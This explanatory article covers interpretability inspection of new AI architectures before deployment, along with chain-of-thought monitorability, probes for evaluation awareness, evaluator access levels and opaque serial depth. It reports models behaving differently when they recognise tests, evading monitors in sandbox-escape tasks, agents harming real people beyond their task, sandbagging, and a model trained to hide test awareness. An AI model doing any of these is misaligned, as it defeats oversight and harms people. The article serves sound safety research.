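# Interpretability analysis of new model architectures before deployment: what it can establish about internal states and what it cannot certify

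## What a new architecture changes and why to inspect it before connecting it

Interpretability is the study of which facts, plans or intermediate results a neural network's internal numbers encode, and how those numbers shape its output. Developers or outside evaluators can use interpretability methods to inspect a new AI system before deployment, while it still runs in an isolated environment without tools, network access or other systems to act on. They try to establish whether the system has properties that would make such access dangerous. They seek assurance, meaning justified confidence that a stated claim about the system holds under stated conditions.

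Since 2024, the leading language models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people and monitoring software can read. Several newer architectures can do more of this work in numbers that nobody can read directly, which makes interpretability analysis before deployment more urgent. Architecture here means the whole computation a model performs when it runs, including any loops and whatever passes from one step to the next.

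### How a standard transformer reaches an answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of some thousands of numbers. The lists pass upward through a stack of layers. In every layer a component named attention lets each position in the text draw on the numbers at earlier positions, and a second component, the feedforward network, then transforms the list at each position on its own. If $h_l$ stands for the list at the current position after layer $l$, then

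$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}, \text{earlier positions}),$$

where $f_l$ is the computation that layer $l$ performs. Training fixes the weights inside $f_l$. The lists themselves change with every input, and researchers call these numbers activations. An internal state is what the activations encode at a given moment, such as a fact, a plan or a belief that a test is under way. After the top layer the model turns the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and begins again at the bottom. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, puts the number of layers in current frontier models at around 100.

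Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, illustrates how a model reasons with the task of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model might first write down 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25. It then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

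A current model could solve this example in a single pass without writing anything. But information moves only upward through the layers, so an activation in layer 40 can influence later positions only from layer 41 upward. Once a result reaches the top layer, it can return to the bottom only through the token the model has just sampled. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model can perform between its bottom and top layers, some of the intermediate results have to go through text.

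That makes the text an interpretable bottleneck, a point that information must pass through in a form people can read. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Networks presumably don't use all of that capacity, but the difference explains why engineers look for a wider path and why people who monitor models would rather keep the text.

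The bottleneck does not constrain reasoning short enough for a single pass, and the text a model writes may not accurately describe its computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring sometimes failed even on tasks where the model needed its chain of thought to succeed, so a model's need to write does not ensure that an observer can learn what matters from the text. The behaviours in that study were all benign and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to dangerous behaviour in frontier systems.

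### The same task in four other designs

**Recurrent depth** changes the least. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per token. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192. A 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 has two initial layers, four that it loops, and two final ones. The user can set it to 8, 32 or 64 loops, and at 64 it makes 260 layer applications per token.

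In such a model, the failed attempt with 5 and 5, the check and the second attempt could all take place in successive loops, and the first text the model writes might be "3 and 7". A reader could not tell this from a lucky first guess. In Raschka's account of the 2025 model, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levels off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming keep improving. This hints that the extra loops do something like multi-step work. Looping may also save compute. One team estimated in September 2026 that a looped design needs roughly 7 to 18% less training compute than a conventional one for the same result. Looping does not force a model to hide its reasoning, because looped models can still write a chain of thought. Raschka stresses that the loops only add computation before each token.

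In **continuous thought**, a model reasons for some steps without producing tokens. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model's final activations at one position are fed directly in as the input to the next. Training begins with examples that have written reasoning steps and replaces these with continuous ones in stages. CODI, from 2025, trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with a handful of continuous ones. Training also makes the model's activations just before the answer in the continuous case more like those in the written case.

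In the two-numbers example, a list of activations now replaces the text "5 and 5 gives 25". The list may encode that attempt, or it may encode several candidate pairs at once, since nothing in the method ties one list to one step of arithmetic. This is latent reasoning in the full sense, because the model reasons in activations instead of text. It can do so over many positions before the next readable token, whereas a looped transformer still has to produce a token each time it finishes its loops.

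The "full-bandwidth" transformer of August 2026, which Raschka also describes, is an intermediate design. It samples a token as usual, then uses a learned gate to mix it with the final activations from the previous position. The model therefore passes information forward in both readable tokens and unreadable activations. A one-billion-parameter model with this feedback wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems with equal or better accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

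**Text diffusion** models don't generate text from left to right. They start from a block of blanks or random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes, settling some positions earlier than others. On the task, such a model might settle "3 and 7" first and fill in the explanation afterwards, even if the explanation comes first on the page. An observer can read the successive drafts, which a left-to-right transformer doesn't produce, but can no longer assume that the model settled the words in the order they appear. How much the drafts reveal depends on what the model passes from one revision to the next. If it passes only tokens, each draft is a kind of bottleneck, because anything carried forward must be encoded in those tokens. If it also passes probabilities or activations, the drafts may omit much of the information carried forward.

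**State-space models**, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, replace attention. A transformer keeps the activations for every earlier token and can look any of them up again. A state-space layer keeps a store of fixed size and updates it with each token. In simplified form,

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$, $s_t$ the store and $y_t$ the output. In Mamba the terms $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ vary with the current input, so the layer can hold on to some information and let other information fade. When the model comes to check 3 times 7, it cannot look back at the question. The requirement that the product be 21 must have survived in the store, among everything else that the store has absorbed.

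Mamba differs from continuous thought, although both carry numbers forward. Mamba still writes one token at a time, and its update is linear in the stored numbers, which limits how much reasoning can happen through the carry-over alone. Mamba is difficult to inspect mostly because it needs different tools. Methods that trace which earlier tokens a transformer attended to don't work on Mamba layers, which have no attention. Hybrid models alternate Mamba and attention layers, so they need both kinds of tool.

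### The case for inspecting first

Developers mostly judge a new model by setting it tasks, including tempting ones, and recording what it does. A model may recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, and this evaluation awareness weakens the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in ten has a dangerous hidden property, that safe models always pass, and that a set of tests exposes 95% of the dangerous models when they do not recognise it. A pass then lowers the chance of the property from 10% to about 0.6%. If the dangerous models instead recognise the tests four times in five and behave well whenever they do, the tests expose only 19% of them, and a pass leaves the chance at about 8%, even though the record of good behaviour would look the same.

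Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. OpenAI had already warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Tests can also miss failures for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways no existing pre-deployment evaluation had caught. OpenAI paused access to it. Inspecting the model's activations might not have caught those failures either, but it would have provided evidence that does not depend on the model meeting the right situation during the test.

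For the past two years, the chain of thought has been the main source of evidence about models besides their behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from what the model reveals. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues warned that the monitorability of the chain of thought might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

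The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, turned the warning into advice about architecture. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), dated 27 January, recommends that developers, all else being equal, prefer architectures that require a chain of thought for serial reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". As described above, standard transformers cannot reason at length without writing. The Forum considers it plausible that monitorability depends on this limit, especially for hard and complex reasoning. A latent design would remove the need to write. Interpretability might one day replace or surpass reading the text, but until it does, the Forum counts the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent designs.

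This is a preference, which the Forum says other considerations may override. The Forum also grants that monitoring the chain of thought misses any harm that requires no complex reasoning. It gives no measure for "similar levels of insight", so a developer who wanted to adopt a looped design would not know what level of interpretability is good enough.

Monitoring models through their visible reasoning has become less reliable since January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, by December, models were increasingly solving hard problems with no visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they also more often got past a monitor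 that saw only their actions. AISI judges that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

An earlier AISI report, from May, had predicted this kind of erosion. Taylor, who co-wrote it, summarised it as finding that many properties oversight relies on were likely to degrade, potentially severely. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

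In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) cites their finding that control over the written reasoning, by contrast, rose during reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards successful answers, and spread to other models that learned from the reasoning of a more controllable one. On one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for the preceding model, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

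This kind of control is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relation between the two varied with the control task and the evaluation. A model that can rewrite its reasoning on request may have no tendency to do so unasked. But the trend does remove the earlier reassurance that models could not disguise their reasoning even if something in their training pushed them to.

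The timing of an inspection matters because errors do more harm once a system can act. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the potential harm when an agent goes wrong grows with its access and the stakes of its task. AISI learned this when it tested agents' hacking ability and gave them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including monitoring during evaluations and tighter control of internet access. After this and similar incidents elsewhere, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that detection after the fact will not be enough.

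A model is usually connected in stages, so it can be inspected before each expansion of access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes without live internet access, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI adds that a July incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face showed that sandboxing alone cannot reliably contain a highly capable model. Isolating a model during an inspection can therefore also fail to contain it.

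### The case against

Scepticism about inspection is reasonable, partly because its benefit remains largely untested. Good behavioural testing already finds many faults. To justify the expense and delay of an inspection, we would need evidence that a team with access to a model's activations makes better deployment decisions than an equally skilled team that has the same amount of time but sees only the model's behaviour. Such evidence is scarce. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly ask whether understanding how models work makes them any safer. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. But they also think it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suited to the failures that behavioural methods miss, and they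 list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that reason in a chain of thought only because it gives more insight than interpretability does. Inspectors of a latent-reasoning model therefore rely most on interpretability tools when the chain of thought, the better-established source of evidence, is missing.

The other objection is that new architectures are the wrong target. Wang and colleagues tie unwritten reasoning to pretraining, which every model undergoes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the computational depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Even a critical LessWrong post, *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that OpenAI attributes the decline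 to growing capability and denies that recurrent depth caused it. *Controllable Chains of Thought* reports that ordinary training also made models harder to monitor, even though the researchers trained them only to adopt a persona and did not teach them concealment.

Astral Codex Ten supports the objection with the example of a four-layer transformer that runs its middle two layers three times. The path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layers of processing, and the blog argues that this makes hiding a plan no easier than it would be in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. On that view, the property to monitor is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable bottleneck, whether that depth comes from loops or from more layers. Raschka doubts that shorter reasoning is alarming. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens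 than its larger counterpart, Sol, for similar performance, and he sees no reason to think Sol is that much less interpretable.

The evidence is mixed. Inc. Russia, reporting on OpenAI research into models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, lists architectural decisions among the causes of lost transparency, along with training methods and the wish to save computation. This account is secondhand and hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by varying the number of loops in two Ouro models over eight tasks. Changes in monitorability between four and eight loops did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the written reasoning (0.248 and 0.172 in two sets of comparisons), so length does not account for the changes in monitorability, at least in these small models.

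The second objection is right about causes, but it implies that standard models need inspection too and gives little reason to exempt the new ones. Pachocki's factor of two describes OpenAI's present models and does not limit other developers' models. Looping is limited in practice because extra loops require more computation and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, developers cannot yet train a model to loop indefinitely until it has solved a problem. But the 2025 research model already lets its operator choose up to 64 loops per token, and a continuous-thought model can extend its unwritten phase for as many positions as its developer allows.

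## Deciding which claims to test and what access they need

No measurement can answer the question "is it safe inside?" An inspection needs a named property and a claim about it that some result could contradict. Let P be the property, for instance an internal state that encodes "this is a test". Inspectors can make four claims about P, each reaching further beyond the data they have recorded:

1. Readable: an observer can read information about P from the model's activations.
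2. Used: the model uses that information, so changing it changes what the model does.
3. Not found: a stated search on a stated set of inputs did not find P.
4. Absent: P is absent on all inputs the system will meet.

The first two claims affirm P and the last two deny it, so a stronger claim does not imply the weaker ones. A poor search can miss P even when it is present, so a "not found" result is informative only if there is evidence that the search would have found P had it been there.

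The distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses is an old one in the theory of causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to interpretability. The bottom rung covers observing that two things occur together, the middle rung covers changing one and watching the other, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

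If activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer may not compute refusal, though, because something encoded in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. But other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may vanish on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training.

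### A worked example: "the model represents that it is being tested"

**Readable.** Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this property in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer they averaged the differences in activations,

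$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right],$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$. Projecting the activation for a new prompt onto $v$ gives a score, and a low score means test-like. This is a very simple probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations. At the best layer of every model, it separated prompts from an honesty benchmark from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

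Benchmark prompts also look different from ordinary requests, and a probe may detect that difference. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe to tell benchmark questions from chat, then gave it ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied separately, labelled only 7.2% as evaluations. Its test prompts came from the same four datasets as its training data, so it may have learned other quirks of those datasets.

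Testing whether a model **uses** a representation requires an intervention. Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of four models as they generated text. In three of them, pushing towards the test side raised a judge's rating of how openly the output showed awareness of a test, by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth responded irregularly and often returned nothing. Without the push, the probe's score barely correlated with what any of the six models wrote (rank correlation below 0.19).

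So the direction can influence what a model writes. It is less clear whether the model uses it in normal operation, because adding a vector as large as the average activation may put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. If adding a smaller vector changes nothing, that does not show that the model ignores the direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes detected the signal in 35 open models, with an AUROC of up to 0.86, but that changing behaviour took strong interventions across several layers.

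Before deploying a system, it is more important to know whether it behaves worse when it does not think it is being tested than whether it mentions tests. The more relevant experiment is therefore to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and check for forbidden actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, has one section on measuring unspoken test awareness and another on inhibiting the representations behind it. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

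If a search doesn't find property P, inspectors need to know how often the search succeeds when P is present. They can measure this by running the search on a model in which P has been planted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained on about 164,000 invented documents. These described a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe a test is under way. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign. When the prompt identified the model as one of that family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam. The rate dropped to 0.1% when the prompt added that this was not an evaluation.

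The team then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used linear probes, a "Jacobian Lens" that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, and "Activation Oracles", copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The best median AUROCs over four datasets were 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. Finding nothing with these tools would be weak evidence that nothing was there. One direction did no better than chance as a probe (median 0.49), but pushing activations along it raised the rate of the sign on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 0.2%. Inspectors can therefore get evidence for "used" from a direction that fails as a probe.

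The low scores may understate how well the detection tools work. If the model sometimes recognised a test without writing the sign used for scoring, some correct detections counted as errors. The sign appeared in response to cues that a prompt was an exam question, but not to cues about the intent behind a request. It was also rare in tasks where the model had tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

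No finite set of tests establishes that a property is **absent**. That claim needs an argument that covers every input, or good reason to think that the tested inputs resemble the ones the system will meet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says of evaluations in general that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings tested. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the sign also appeared in 14.8% of answers to ordinary user requests, so the property can appear where nobody is testing.

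The claim that bare recognition of tests is "absent" is also almost certainly false, since Heidari and colleagues could read it in every model they tried. Inspectors would do better to choose a narrower P, such as "the model recognises a test and therefore holds back from an action it would otherwise take". Finding that would be a reason not to connect the system, and inspectors have at least some hope of not finding it.

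### What to fix before looking

The choice of prompts can determine the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations of six wordings that announce a test and six that announce ordinary use. Across four models from one family, the correlation between probe score and model size moved from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the ordinary-use wording changed. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. When Noël also varied technical details that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop, those details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single share. Adding wordings could fix the comparison, but adding test items could not. An inspector who makes these choices after seeing the scores can select the ones that support a preferred conclusion.

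A plan for the worked example would therefore list its inputs in advance: several wordings for tests and for ordinary use, ordinary requests in benchmark format, tests in conversational format, and tasks like those the system will do once connected. It would name the layers, token positions and software settings, and set the detection threshold on separate data, for instance at the point where the probe raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. An AUROC does not determine this threshold, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

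The planted property should go into a copy of the new model where possible, because a detection rate measured in a standard transformer may not carry over to a looped one. Both the tool and the model need controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. The control for the model is a version without the loops or continuous steps that is otherwise as similar as the developer can make it. If the property appears equally in both versions, the new mechanism is probably not the cause, though the property may still be a reason to withhold access.

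Finally, the plan should specify which results would rule out connecting the model to a network and which would be inconclusive. For example (the figures are invented), a developer might refuse network access if suppressing the test representation raises the rate of forbidden actions by more than two percentage points. Because a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence when the probe misses more planted cases, the developer might also record the search as inconclusive if the probe catches fewer than 80% of them.

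### What the developer has to share

An evaluator who sees only outputs can ask the model whether it is in a test, but the question changes the input, and the answer does not reveal whether the model had recognised the original test. The model's written reasoning gives a lower bound on recognition, which is sometimes misleading. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models, in which Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked after the interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so someone who read only the reasoning would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

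Testing whether a state is readable requires recorded activations, and testing whether the model uses it requires the ability to change activations during a run. Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights for either test, because the developer can run the model and return the results. For a looped or continuous-thought model, the access agreement should cover the activations from every loop and everything passed from one position to the next. One recording per layer would leave out much of the computation that prompted the inspection.

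To support a claim of "not found", evaluators need to plant the property in a copy of the model by training it, which requires access to the weights or to a training service the developer runs. Access to the training data helps them choose inputs, for example by showing whether the data included descriptions of the tests they plan to use. Intermediate checkpoints, or copies saved during training, show when a property arose. In two models from the Olmo family, Heidari and colleagues could already read the test direction after pretraining, but the first round of further training changed it. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after that round was 0.72 in one model and 0.83 in the other, where 1 means identical. Directions from later stages had a similarity of at least 0.998. Inspectors who build a probe on the pretrained model should therefore recheck it after the first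 round of further training. No amount of access is enough to establish "absent", because that claim also depends on how people will use the system.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Evaluators commonly distinguish between black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (all internals). Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sort techniques by the access they need in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, needs only black-box access. Steering needs at least grey-box access, as do sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of learned features.

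*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into three access levels, matched to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At AL1, evaluators get at least 20 working days to query the model, including a version without safety training, and can read its chain of thought. With this access, they can offer basic assurance but will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities. AL2 adds fine-tuning, output token probabilities and control over sampling, so evaluators can run more targeted and reliable tests. AL3 adds more time, activations, gradients, details of the training data and full internal reports. It supports the most accurate risk assessments and lets evaluators check the developer's own safety results.

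The proposal counts some activations as grey-box access but does not list them under AL2. As written, an AL2 evaluator could plant a property by fine-tuning but could not search the activations for it, so evaluators could test the claims "readable" and "used" only at AL3. In January, Charnock and colleagues noted that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. They also tie the access levels to capability and risk, so a looped model that is no more capable than its predecessor might qualify for AL1. At that level, the most detailed view evaluators get of the model's reasoning is its chain of thought, which the loops make less necessary.

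*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far an auditor's conclusion relies on the company's own statements. The levels cover the company's practices as well as its models, and the cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors can conclude | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, limited documents | They found no glaring problem in one system | Capabilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
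| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | They reproduced internal evaluations, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and all relevant records | They can see all major training runs and deployments | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
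| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | The company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year and the two highest levels no earlier than 2027. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors use a model's internals, for instance to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), and verify that the model they examined is the one in use. This verification matters when a model is inspected before connection, because adding a tool or relaxing a filter can change the risk even if the weights stay the same.

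A high assurance level does not improve the auditor's tools. An AAL-3 auditor with access to every activation and a completely honest developer could still get an AUROC of only 0.7 from the best available tool. The certificate would be accurate about the company's conduct but would not establish whether the model has the internal property being tested.

### Developers' objections

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities of output tokens can reveal a model's dimensions, and that activations and gradients may help an attacker reconstruct parameters or even weights. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model without safety training, or carry know-how from one company to its competitor. Supervising outside evaluators takes staff time as well. The risk to trade secrets is greater with a new architecture, because the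 design itself may be secret and an evaluator has to learn something about it to choose where to record activations.

The usual solution is to leave the model where it is and run the evaluator's tests there. Evaluators can run approved measurements on the developer's servers through an interface. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, can hide the weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, who could otherwise train the model for those tests. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of such an enclave with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. They also suggest borrowing "clean rooms" from company mergers, where a separate team studies confidential material and takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, non-disclosure agreements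 and one staff member to coordinate the work. Working on site would avoid sending anything out. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the preferred format in 2025, but not yet feasible.

These measures seem sufficient for running a fixed probe or a planned intervention. They suit exploratory work less well, because an evaluator who needs approval for each measurement cannot easily follow up an unexpected result. They also let the developer refuse access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from the assessor Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues propose a rule from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it, and the company should be able to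 take the dispute to arbitration.

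## Measuring how much reasoning the architecture can hide

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between interpretable bottlenecks. It depends on the architecture, so an inspector can estimate it without running the model, and a developer who will not share activations can still share it. An upper bound on this depth holds for every input, which tests cannot establish. If the bound is 5,000, no prompt can make the model do work that needs more than 5,000 dependent steps between one readable token and the next, where "readable" means that a person can read the token without a probe.

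### From layers to circuits

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of how much reasoning an architecture can hide, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. A normalisation step might count as its own layer or as part of another, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

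A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which performs one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run in parallel, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Depth matters for oversight because some problems seem to need many sequential steps. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of any practical size cannot solve certain planning problems.

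For a language model, the circuit covers the whole run, with the output of each pass wired to the input of the next. The inspector marks the nodes a person can read, which for an ordinary transformer are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. The opaque serial depth is then the longest path between marked nodes:

$$\text{depth} = \max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

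Here $u$ is a readable node, $C$ is any circuit that computes $u$ from the readable nodes before it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit.

The measure uses the minimum depth over circuits because programmers can write the same function in many ways. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, takes three parallel steps. Without the minimum, a developer could change the figure by rewriting code without changing what the model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters, because otherwise a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

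Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code already describes one such circuit. A low bound is reassuring because the true depth cannot exceed it, though a high one may only mean that nobody has looked for a shallower circuit.

### Two calculations

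Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, every unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, every unit multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the four results in pairs (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
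- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding a layer raises it more than widening the existing ones. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13, while doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers takes just one more step than adding four.

The same accounting works for a real model. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 transformer blocks, each with an attention component and a feedforward network. In 22 of them attention looks back over at most 512 tokens, and each of these blocks has depth 169. In the other four it looks back over the whole text of $T$ tokens, and the depth is $151 + 2\log_2 T$. About half of the 151 comes from seven sums over lists of 1,152 numbers, at 11 steps each. Looking up the input token adds 19, a final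 normalisation 17 and the output layer 12:

$$19 + 22 \cdot 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 17 + 12 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T.$$

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, $\log_2 T$ is 15 and the bound is 4,490. Doubling the length would add 8.

| Model | Blocks | Bound worked out by hand | At maximum length | From the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 5,728 |
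| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released, which adds up the depths of the operations in a model's code and doesn't need a trained model. Its results are 27 to 29% higher than the hand calculation because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds, whereas checking a new architecture by hand can take hours and is prone to mistakes.

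### How depth grows in different designs

How the bound grows as developers scale up a design matters more than exact figures. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the list of numbers at each position, $T$ the number of tokens in the text, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of steps of continuous thought. The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

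| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Continuous thought | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

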